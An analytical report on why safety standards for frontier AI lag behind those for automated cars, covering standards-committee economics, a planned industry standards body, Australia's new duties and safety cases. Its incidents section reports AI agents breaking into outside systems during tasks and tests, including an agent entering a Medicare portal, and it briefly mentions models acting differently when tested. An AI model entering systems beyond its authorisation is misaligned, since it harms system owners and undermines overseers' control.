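Car developers include many more companies than pioneers such as Tesla, Mobileye and Waymo. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers driver assistance, so nearly every carmaker and many suppliers have a stake in its wording. The counts below are approximate, and most depend on which companies one includes.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Car groups that each sell at least two million vehicles a year | 15–20 | Toyota, Volkswagen, BYD |
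| Main suppliers of driver-assistance systems and chips | About 12 | Mobileye, Bosch, Nvidia |
| Companies running driverless taxis | About 10 | Waymo, Baidu, Pony.ai |
| Countries involved in ISO/PAS 8800 | 17 | |
| Frontier AI developers in the United States | 5–10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Frontier AI developers worldwide | 10–15 | The above, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba |

Frontier AI development is concentrated in fewer companies than the road-vehicle industry. The American figure is Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate, and the federal testing body has agreements with only five companies. Counting only driverless-taxi companies would remove most of the difference, but they are a small part of the industry that ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

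Having few developers speeds up agreement less at ISO, because a document on frontier AI could easily attract as many countries as ISO/PAS 8800 did, including some with many users of the models but no frontier developer.

Civil aviation is another reason not to assume that having few developers makes agreement faster. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets, yet work on ED-324, the aviation standard on machine learning, has been slow. Suppliers and regulators also have a say in that standard, so its slow progress is imperfect evidence of how quickly a small number of companies can agree.

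### Why two parties can take years to agree

Economists often model a deadlocked committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts each side and the first to give in loses. According to *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004), evolutionary biologists developed the first such models to study conflict.

In a simple version, two sides each want their own proposal to become the standard. A side loses v if it concedes, perhaps because it would have to redesign its product, and c for each period of delay. Both sides know v and c.

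A side that waits for one more short moment, dt, pays c × dt. In return, the other side might give in during that moment, which would save the first side from losing v. If the other side gives in at rate λ, the chance of this is λ × dt. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side is indifferent between waiting and conceding:

c × dt = λ × dt × v, so λ = c/v

Each side therefore gives in at rate c/v. The deadlock ends as soon as either of them does, which happens at twice that rate:

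expected delay = 1 ÷ (2c/v) = v/(2c)

Suppose two AI developers disagree about which test for biological risk a standard should require. Switching to the other's test would cost either company $60 million, and each month without a standard costs each of them $1 million in duplicated audits and lost sales. Each company then has about a 1 in 60 chance of giving in each month, so the expected delay is 30 months. There is a 14% chance they will still be deadlocked after five years.

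If delay cost each company $2 million a month, the expected wait would fall to 15 months. At $250,000 a month, it would be ten years. All of these disputes involve only two companies, the minimum for a dispute.

On average, the companies also gain nothing from the contest. In the original example, each has an even chance of avoiding a $60 million loss, which is worth $30 million, but spends an average of $30 million on waiting.

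The model also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately, as Myatt (2005) discusses in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*. This may happen when everyone sees one company as the natural leader, as they perhaps once saw IBM in computing. An industry with one dominant company might therefore agree quickly, but frontier AI has several strong rivals.

### Vested interests and larger committees

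In Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009, final version 2012), each side privately knows how good its own proposal is. The side with the better proposal holds out longer, so the delay does some good by selecting the better standard.

The delay is proportional to the sides' vested interest, which Farrell and Simcoe measure by how much more of the benefits the winner gets than the loser. If winning brings no extra benefit, the better proposal wins without delay.

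They also find that a neutral party can improve the outcome by breaking the deadlock, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better. The neutral party could be a government agency that sets a deadline, a committee member with the deciding vote, or a large customer. So a government could speed up agreement on frontier AI without approving any models itself.

The effect of adding parties is less clear. Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, consider contests in which firms keep paying the full cost of delay after they give up, as in standard setting. They find that when each firm gives up doesn't depend on the number of surplus rivals. But if only one proposal can win, all the other firms have to give up, and the last to do so will probably take longer in a larger group. This is a reason to expect agreement to come sooner with fewer developers.

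In a different model, from Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), adding members could lengthen or shorten the delay in reaching agreement. Members can offer concessions, and their proposals improve over time, so some delay is worthwhile. In very large committees, the wasteful part of the delay disappears because each member has so little chance of winning that it has little reason to fight.

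### Evidence from internet standards

Simcoe also tested how much vested interests mattered at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. The data cover drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming a big business. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

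The IETF also publishes documents that are not standards, such as technical advice and experimental ideas. They go through the same publication process, but companies have much less reason to fight over them because the IETF doesn't endorse them. These documents took an average of 595 days, compared with 774 for standards. Simcoe used them to separate delays caused by commercial conflict from delays with other causes, such as a slow committee chair or a difficult subject.

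Simcoe calculated the share of email addresses on each working group's discussion list that belonged to commercial organisations. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. The 30-point rise in private-sector participation during the 1990s therefore added about eight months to a typical standard.

The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 days when he corrects for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts off the standards track. The effect was strongest for applications and data transport, where companies were developing new products.

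These results are good evidence that commercial interests slow down agreement, but they don't show whether having fewer companies speeds it up, because Simcoe didn't test the effect of committee size. Also, the IETF writes compatibility standards, which often require a committee to choose one design. A safety committee can sometimes accept two different tests, which lowers the stakes.

Some possible requirements for frontier AI have high stakes for developers. For example, a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would barely affect a company that sells access to its models, but it could put a company that gives its weights away out of business. Those two companies might take longer to agree on that rule than 20 carmakers would take to agree on how to document their training data.

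AI developers may lose little by waiting. Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides prefer either proposal to no standard, but an AI developer might prefer no standard. It would then lose nothing from delay and have no reason to concede. An approval requirement would give developers more to lose by waiting, and public pressure could do the same to a lesser degree.

None of these models includes the time needed to write the document, so removing every commercial conflict would not make a frontier standard immediate.

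### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

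Under the proposal, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The new body would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, with formal rules to follow once the tests had proved reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading AI companies would fund the body and that its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

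The heads of the other two companies largely agreed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

The government seemed interested at first. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The SEC would have supervised the new body, since it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator.

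That route stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The industry was also divided. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea.

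The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began talking to each other before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with the other two.

In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan adds that they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people for chief executive. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It had apparently not launched by early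 December.

If the new body launches in January 2027 and starts writing immediately, work will have begun about 4.2 years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 5.9 years for cars. The lag would be just over five years if the body finished a first standard within a year, or about seven and a half if it drafted at the pace of ISO/PAS 8800. Both estimates depend on counting a document from this body as a standard.

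The companies went from a public proposal to a tentative name for their organisation in under three months, but this is weak evidence that they will write standards quickly. Agreeing to create an organisation doesn't commit any of them to an expensive test. They also chose one another as partners, and Meta's reported opposition suggests that a larger group would have found it harder to agree.

### Objections to a standards body run by developers

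Companies may write rules that suit themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, argues for stronger oversight in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) discusses an economic theory that also supports this concern, predicting that companies will choose the friendliest standards body that can still persuade their customers.

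The same theory suggests a limit, because a body that approved everything would not persuade anyone. The independent board members in Hassabis's proposal could also help, but it is unclear whether the three companies have kept them. If they haven't, outsiders will have little reason to trust the results.

Smaller companies fear that the leaders will use safety rules to keep them out. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant companies deciding who may help write them. Expensive tests could burden smaller developers most, and those that publish their weights might face rules designed for companies that can withdraw a model after release.

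One answer is to start with a few companies and let others join before any rule becomes binding. But the first members would already have shaped the text by then, and newcomers might have to accept it unchanged. The standards could also set lighter duties for less capable models.

Chinese developers are harder to include. They are unlikely to join a body that was founded by three American companies and that the US government might later supervise. Without them, the body may agree sooner but cover fewer of the world's most capable models. It could later offer its text to ISO as a publicly available specification. Chinese experts could then take part, but the national bodies might reopen disputes that the smaller group had avoided.

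Competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies could fairly easily defend an agreement on how to test for biological risks, but an agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Courts might also object if the leading companies used a standard to exclude competitors.

A 2004 US law exempts standards organisations that register from the triple damages that courts can otherwise award in competition cases. However, the law is meant for organisations with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Admitting more members would make the new body easier to defend, but might also make it slower.

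Even a good standard achieves little if companies can ignore it. Farrell and Simcoe note that standards organisations usually can't enforce their standards. Compatibility standards partly enforce themselves, because a product that doesn't meet them may not work with others. A model released without a safety test works just as well for most customers, so its developer has less reason to comply.

FINRA can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the industry because American law gives it that power. The new body would have no such legal power, and the companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. It could refuse to certify a model, which would matter if large customers, insurers or governments insisted on certification. A government could also write the standard into law later, starting from a text that developers had already used.

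## Whether physical harm and a fixed use make standards easier to write

Even developers who want a standard have to agree on what it should require. This seems easier for carmakers, because crashes are visible and a driving system has a single use. Visible harm puts pressure on people to begin writing a standard, so it mainly affects how soon they start. Drafting time depends more on whether the product has a fixed use, because the writers then know what it has to do safely.

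Visible harm matters less than one might expect. ISO opened the ISO/PAS 8800 project more than five years after a driver died while using Autopilot, while Australia announced duties for frontier developers two months after learning of a single intrusion by an AI model. A fixed use probably does make standards easier to write, but a committee can partly make up for the lack of one by writing about a few named dangers or about how a developer works.

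### What crash reports measure

Safety researchers usually express road risk as crashes, injuries or deaths per mile to compare fleets of different sizes. In recent years, the US rate has been roughly 1.2 deaths and 75 injuries per 100 million miles.

These rates show how far a company's cars must drive before their record means much. If harmful events happen at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). Setting that chance at 5% gives the distance a fleet must cover without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r:

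m = 3.0 ÷ r

A fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it kills fewer people than average, but only 4 million miles without an injury to show that it injures fewer. A large robotaxi fleet can drive 4 million miles in weeks. A low injury rate is early evidence of a low death rate, though it doesn't guarantee one.

In June 2021, NHTSA, the American regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or level 2 driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and minor ones involving automated driving systems monthly. On the form, they give the place, weather, speed and injuries, and say whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain.

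The crash reports don't include total mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but not every company does. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data to it also learns of crashes that another would miss, so it may report more crashes only because it detects more of them.

Even so, crash data make it possible for a standard to require a manufacturer to set a target, check it against results on the road and act if the cars fall short. The ballot draft of ISO/PAS 8800, dated August 2024, has sections on collecting field data, evaluating field risk and retraining the AI system.

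### Harms that are rare or hard to trace

Frontier AI has no good measure of use comparable to miles driven. A developer can count conversations, but a million requests for recipes don't help estimate the risk from one request about a virus.

The worst harms people fear from frontier AI, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands, have not happened. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of such an attack was below 1%, a government would need 300 years without one, by the formula above. Developers replace their models so often that nearly all of that record would come from models no longer in use.

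Harm is also harder to trace to a chatbot than to a car. After a crash, investigators have a damaged car at a known place, and often a recording of what the system did. Investigators of an attack would have to work out how much a chatbot added to what the attacker could have found in textbooks. The attacker might have spread the questions over several accounts, or run a downloaded model that kept no record.

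Writers of AI standards can use substitutes for observed harm, such as tests of what a model can do. Road safety researchers also use substitutes, such as minor collisions in place of deaths, but both happen often enough for researchers to check how well one predicts the other. That check isn't possible for a test meant to predict a catastrophe that has never occurred.

### AI models entered real systems in 2026

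Less severe harms do now leave a record. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

OpenAI described incidents during tests that two outside organisations ran on its models. The UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access so that the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. Irregular, a security testing company, meant to keep its tests offline, but a setup error let the models reach the public internet.

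The intrusion with the clearest political effect began when OpenAI gave an internal agent an ordinary task, researching medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the intrusion from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

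| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government publishes the terms of a review | 97 |
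| 10 November | The government announces mandatory duties | 144 |

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient-level records or personal information.

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and Services Australia apparently learned of it only from OpenAI's email. A serious car crash usually has witnesses, but the number of known AI intrusions depends heavily on how carefully developers search their own logs and what they choose to disclose. According to the Israeli technology outlet CTech, OpenAI acknowledged that there is no established standard for what a company should disclose when its models behave in unintended ways.

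### Australia's new duties

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate safety and security duties for frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties:

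- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit models to independent evaluation
- notify the government quickly of significant incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update practices as standards develop

The title of Mills's article is premature, since the government had not published a bill. It expects to legislate in early 2027.

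The June intrusion only partly explains the duties, though White presents them as the government's response to it in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The prime minister had promised a set of "Australian Standards for AI" in a 15 July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, almost two months before OpenAI's email. On the same day, the government set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department (PM&C) to design the standards and put them into law, according to the department's page *Office of AI*.

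At that stage, the published plans focused on copyright and on the electricity and water that large data centres use. Even these plans were a change of direction. *Australian AI Update*, a briefing from the law firm White & Case, notes that Australia had relied on voluntary guidance and that its Productivity Commission had recommended against mandatory guardrails as recently as August 2025. *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, from the law firm Gadens, describes the July plan as mandatory but not an attempt to legislate for every eventuality.

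After OpenAI's email, the government ordered a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* said the review would inform the AI standards and Australia's work with other countries on common standards for reporting safety incidents. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Xinhua, one of them was only to consider mandatory reporting, so the announcement went further than that recommendation required.

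The intrusion therefore probably didn't start the Australian project, but it seems to have widened a plan mostly about data centres to cover the safety of frontier models as well.

Despite their name, the Australian standards are law, not technical standards, so they would not end the standards lag. They may still create demand for a technical standard, because a regulator that requires independent evaluation has to decide what counts as adequate, and evaluators will want to know that before they start work.

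### Incidents and the time to start

The automotive record gives little reason to think that deaths quickly lead to standards. A driver using Autopilot died in May 2016, and ISO registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project five years and four months later. NHTSA's reporting order came five years after the death. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and UL published UL 4600 about two years later. The Tempe crash may have sped up work on UL 4600, but companies were already preparing driverless services and had other reasons to want a standard.

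Australia went from email to announcement in 61 days, which looks very fast in comparison, but an announcement takes much less work than an international project, and the Australian government already had an office preparing legislation. The government was also the victim, and governments may react more slowly when a model breaks into a private company, especially one in another country.

The Australian case also suggests that non-physical harm can prompt action. The intrusion apparently injured nobody, but it had a date, an identifiable victim and a developer that admitted what had happened. Many road deaths share these features, so the features can't explain why Australia moved faster. Existing public concern about AI probably contributed. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links the announcement to worldwide unease after a string of hacking incidents.

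Incidents don't explain everything that happened in 2026. Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body on 14 July, before Anthropic disclosed its first intrusion and before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. The later disclosures may have encouraged Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to continue without government backing, though none has said so.

Four years have already passed since ChatGPT's launch, so incidents can shorten only the remaining wait. A standard written in response to the events of 2026 might also concentrate on what has already gone wrong. Computer intrusions now have victims and timelines, while biological attacks and loss of control do not, so a committee could leave the gravest dangers until later.

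### From a vehicle function to a safety argument

Once a committee starts, a fixed use makes its work more concrete. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a method for carmakers but does not specify how to detect a pedestrian. In the August 2024 draft, the carmaker starts from safety work on the whole vehicle, derives requirements for the AI component, and uses them to design the data and the tests. The results support an assurance argument, which explains why the AI system is safe enough.

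Under ISO 26262, the older electronics standard, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. They can't judge the last two without knowing where and how people will use the vehicle.

Much of that description comes from the operational design domain. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the steps might go for a driverless car that has to detect pedestrians.

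1. **Function.** The car brakes for people in its path. Its operational design domain is city streets with speeds up to 50 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, when it is dry or raining. Snow and fog are outside it.
2. **Hazard.** The car fails to brake and hits someone. Braking for no reason is another hazard, because the vehicle behind may hit the car, so the maker can't simply make the detector as sensitive as possible.
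3. **Safety requirement.** At 50 km/h, the car travels 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and slows by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs 6.9 + 19.3 = 26.2 metres to stop. The maker adds a margin and requires the camera system to detect a pedestrian at 30 metres. It also decides that the whole car may miss one pedestrian in 10 million encounters. If a separate laser sensor misses one in 1,000, the camera may miss one in 10,000, provided that the two fail independently.
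4. **Data.** The maker lists four kinds of lighting, two kinds of weather, six groups of pedestrians (including children and wheelchair users) and five positions relative to the car. That makes 240 combinations, and the training and test data must include all of them.
5. **Tests.** By the earlier formula, 30,000 encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the camera meets its limit. Testing the whole car against its own limit would take 30 million.
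6. **Assurance argument.** The maker sets out why the evidence supports the claim that the car is safe enough, and states its assumptions. One is that the car can tell when fog is forming and stop safely.

Even this example has weak points. If 30,000 encounters are spread evenly, each combination gets 125. Even if the camera misses no one in those 125 encounters, that shows only that it misses fewer than 2.4% of pedestrians in that combination. A good overall result could hide a serious weakness in detecting, for example, wheelchair users at night. Heavy rain might also blind both sensors at once, and multiplying their failure rates would then make the car look much safer than it is.

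But the engineers know what to do about these problems. They can collect more night scenes, test both sensors together in rain, or remove heavy rain from the operational design domain.

It is uncertain how much drafting time a fixed use saves. ISO still needed 39 months for ISO/PAS 8800, and the aviation committee has taken longer, although aircraft systems have narrowly defined uses. A fixed use therefore doesn't guarantee a quick standard, but it is unclear from these cases how long the same committees would have needed for systems without a fixed use.

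### Where the steps break for a general-purpose model

Each carmaker can define the use of every function in its own vehicles, so ISO did not have to. A committee on frontier AI could also leave this to developers, but they would struggle to do it.

| Step | Pedestrian detection | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Brake for people in the car's path | Almost any task that a user can describe |
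| Hazard | The car hits someone, or brakes for no reason | No complete list |
| Safety requirement | Detect a pedestrian at 30 metres | Often depends on who is asking and why |
| Data | Scenes from the operational design domain | Huge collections of text and images, mostly unrelated to any one hazard |
| Tests | A sample of likely encounters | Must allow for attackers, and for models that recognise a test |
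| Assurance argument | Holds while the car stays within its operational design domain | May fail when someone adds a tool or changes the instructions |

The Medicare intrusion illustrates the first break. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and an engineer who started from that function might have listed false figures or invented sources as hazards. The break-in to a government server came from how the agent chose to do the task, not from the task itself.

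Requirements are harder to write for frontier AI than for road vehicles because the same output can be safe or dangerous depending on who uses it. An explanation of how a virus infects cells helps a vaccine researcher and might help an attacker. A vehicle standard can require the same response to a pedestrian at 30 metres whoever owns the car.

A failure rate from a random sample is much less useful for predicting how a model will perform under attack than how a car will perform on ordinary streets, because attackers are trying to cause failures. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 10,000. An attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attackers may do much better, because they learn from each refusal.

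Developers could get some of the benefit of a fixed use by giving an agent something like a vehicle's operational design domain. A company might let it visit only certain websites, use only certain tools and spend no more than a fixed sum. Engineers could then list what the agent can damage. But customers pay for general-purpose models partly because the models have few such limits. One configuration error can also remove the limits, as Irregular's tests show.

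### Open problems in risk management

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of defining use among many problems collected from the research literature. The paper follows the usual stages of risk management: planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks. According to the paper, existing AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, and developers' emerging safety practices do not fully match established risk management and may even undermine it.

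They argue that developers must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse at the planning stage, as well as the intended use. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a frontier system can do depends on the prompt, the tools it has and the other software around it. Researchers have produced more and more lists of possible harms, but most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers have been uneven in adopting documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits.

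Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of open problem, and each would probably affect drafting time differently. Where scientists disagree or don't know the answer, a standard has to wait for research or leave a gap, because more committee meetings won't settle the question. Where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, experts on a committee can negotiate a solution, though slowly. Where people agree on good practice but companies don't follow it, a committee could write the requirement now.

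They don't propose solutions or estimate how long any of this will take. They also warn that a short list of problems in an area may mean that researchers have barely explored it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases for frontier AI. In established industries, a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". That definition assumes a fixed use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

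Feakins and colleagues nevertheless think that frontier developers can use safety cases. Their main criticism is that AI alignment researchers often build the argument just before release, from tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers justify calling an engine safe with both test results and design decisions made throughout its development. A safety case for an AI model should likewise cover choices about training, and developers should maintain it after release until they retire the model.

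They also object to a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into "hard standards", because a hard standard stays fixed and a safety case has to change with the system and its surroundings. If they are right, a committee should not prescribe one argument for every model. It could still require developers to make an argument and keep it up to date, and it could specify what evidence the argument must consider. ISO's draft for cars takes roughly this approach, with general requirements for assurance arguments and an example structure in a non-binding annex.

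### Writing about named dangers or about the developer

A committee can write a standard without knowing every use of a model if it starts from a particular danger. If the danger is that the model helps an unskilled person break into a company's network, the committee can require the developer to show either that the model lacks the necessary skill or that its safeguards prevent such help. It can then specify tests for each claim. Several companies already organise their policies around capability thresholds of this kind.

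Even critics such as Feakins and colleagues, who want frontier AI to follow established safety engineering more closely, begin with named hazards rather than a list of uses. Their case study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and a model that deceives its developer about its aims.

This approach fixes the first two steps of the chain but not the testing problem. Attackers will still look for the worst case, and a model may still behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The list could also omit the next serious danger. Unauthorised access by a model doing a harmless task is an obvious entry after 2026, but a committee that finished its list in 2022 might have left it out.

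The committee could instead regulate how the developer works. All six of Australia's planned duties do this, and none requires anyone to predict what customers will ask a model to do. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers process at length, including safety management, the dataset life cycle and confidence in software tools. A committee could probably write such requirements for frontier AI faster than it could agree on tests.

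However, two developers could follow the same process and release models with very different risks. One might search hard for dangerous behaviour, while the other completes every document but learns little. Safety engineers call the second result "paper safety". A process standard can make this less likely by requiring outside evaluators to check the work, but the evaluators need some idea of what a good result looks like, which depends on questions that researchers have not settled.

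A committee could publish the process requirements first and add tests for particular dangers as the science improves. ISO is following a similar order for cars, with general requirements in ISO 8800-2 and detailed ones for machine learning in later parts. For frontier AI, the first document might then be drafted fairly quickly, while tests of whether a model is safe could take years longer.

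## Whether company frameworks and codes of practice count as standards

AI companies began publishing rules for frontier safety within a year of ChatGPT's launch. Four years after the launch, no recognised standards body appears to have published a standard on the subject, and the existing documents serve only some of the functions of a standard. The EU's code of practice comes closest to being one. If it counts as a standard, the lag was 2.6 years; otherwise, the lag is four years so far.

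### The frontier record since ChatGPT

| Date | Document | Who stands behind it | Years since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | Leading American developers | 0.6 |
| September 2023 | First frontier safety framework | Anthropic | 0.8 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul | 16 companies, later 20 | 1.5 |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission and the developers that sign | 2.6 |
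| 2025 | AEF-1, on outside evaluations | A group of independent evaluators | 2–3 |
| July 2026 | International guidance on evaluating AI | Government institutes from nine countries and the EU | 3.6 |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Six American companies | 3.8 |
| October 2026 | UK best-practice program | The UK AI Security Institute | 3.9 |

The 2023 commitments were brief. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have people inside and outside their firms try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, including help with biological and cyber attacks. The promise applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it excluded GPT-4. The companies intended to keep the promise until regulations covered the same issues.

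A frontier safety framework goes further, because the company must also say how it will respond to a bad result. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that the government encouraged companies to publish their policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, which leaves about eight that apparently had not.

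The EU code gives developers of the most capable models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs must send its framework to the EU's AI Office. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

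AEF-1 is narrower in scope. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test other people's models, wrote it to set minimum conditions for outside evaluations, such as the tester's independence and access to the model. It doesn't set a level of danger at which a model fails.

The most recent agreement between companies has two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The text is two pages long and asks each company for four layers of control:

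- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and that stop it getting into computer systems it wasn't meant to enter
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

Two weeks later, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute said it would work with developers on the practices the field most urgently needs. It hopes these practices could later inform formal technical standards, but does not want to make them compulsory.

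### No formal standard on frontier safety

That hope implies that the formal standards are still to come, and other evidence supports this. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a group led by Oxford University, with contributors from AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada, compared company frameworks with existing standards. The group had to use general documents, mainly ISO 31000 on risk management and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The paper describes existing AI risk standards as designed for systems that came before general-purpose AI, and addresses its recommendations to the writers of future standards.

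Europe's overdue harmonised standards cover high-risk uses, so finishing them wouldn't end the lag for frontier models, whose developers still rely on the code of practice. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a risk profile for generative AI, but it is voluntary guidance from a government agency.

The six signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, three of them plan to set up a standards body, and the UK institute has its program. None of this preparatory work is yet a project at a recognised standards body. The time to start for frontier AI is therefore at least four years so far, and it will pass the 5.9 years that cars took if no such project begins by autumn 2028.

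### Comparing documents of the same kind

Like Anthropic, car companies published their own policies, and they did so long before ISO finished ISO/PAS 8800. Comparing Anthropic's 2023 framework with the ISO document to conclude that frontier AI was eight years faster would therefore be misleading.

In September 2016, the American regulator NHTSA issued voluntary guidance on automated vehicles and invited companies to explain how they dealt with 15 safety topics. Waymo published its first safety report in October 2017. In July 2019, 11 companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published a long joint white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*. All three documents came out before Waymo's first paid driverless rides, in about October 2019.

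| Kind of document | Frontier AI, from ChatGPT | Driverless cars, from the first paid rides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government guidance | 0.9 years (UK, autumn 2023) | 3 years before |
| One company's published policy | 0.8 years (Anthropic) | 2 years before (Waymo) |
| Text agreed by several companies | 0.6 years (White House commitments) | 3 months before (*Safety First*) |
| Standard from a recognised body other than ISO | None after 4 years | Half a year (UL 4600) |
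| ISO document on AI safety in the field | None after 4 years | 5.2 years (ISO/PAS 8800) |

In every row where both fields have a document, driverless cars had theirs sooner, partly because the cars were late and companies had years to write about them before they could sell them. Cars look slower if the count starts from Autopilot in October 2015, since the government guidance then took 0.9 years, the same as for frontier AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 took 9.2 years. But Waymo's report and the white paper weren't about driver assistance, so they can't be used to measure the lag from Autopilot.

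The EU code and AEF-1 are missing from the table because neither has a close automotive equivalent. The code is guidance on how to comply with a law, whereas the UN rules for driverless cars are law. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a much less established standards organisation than UL.

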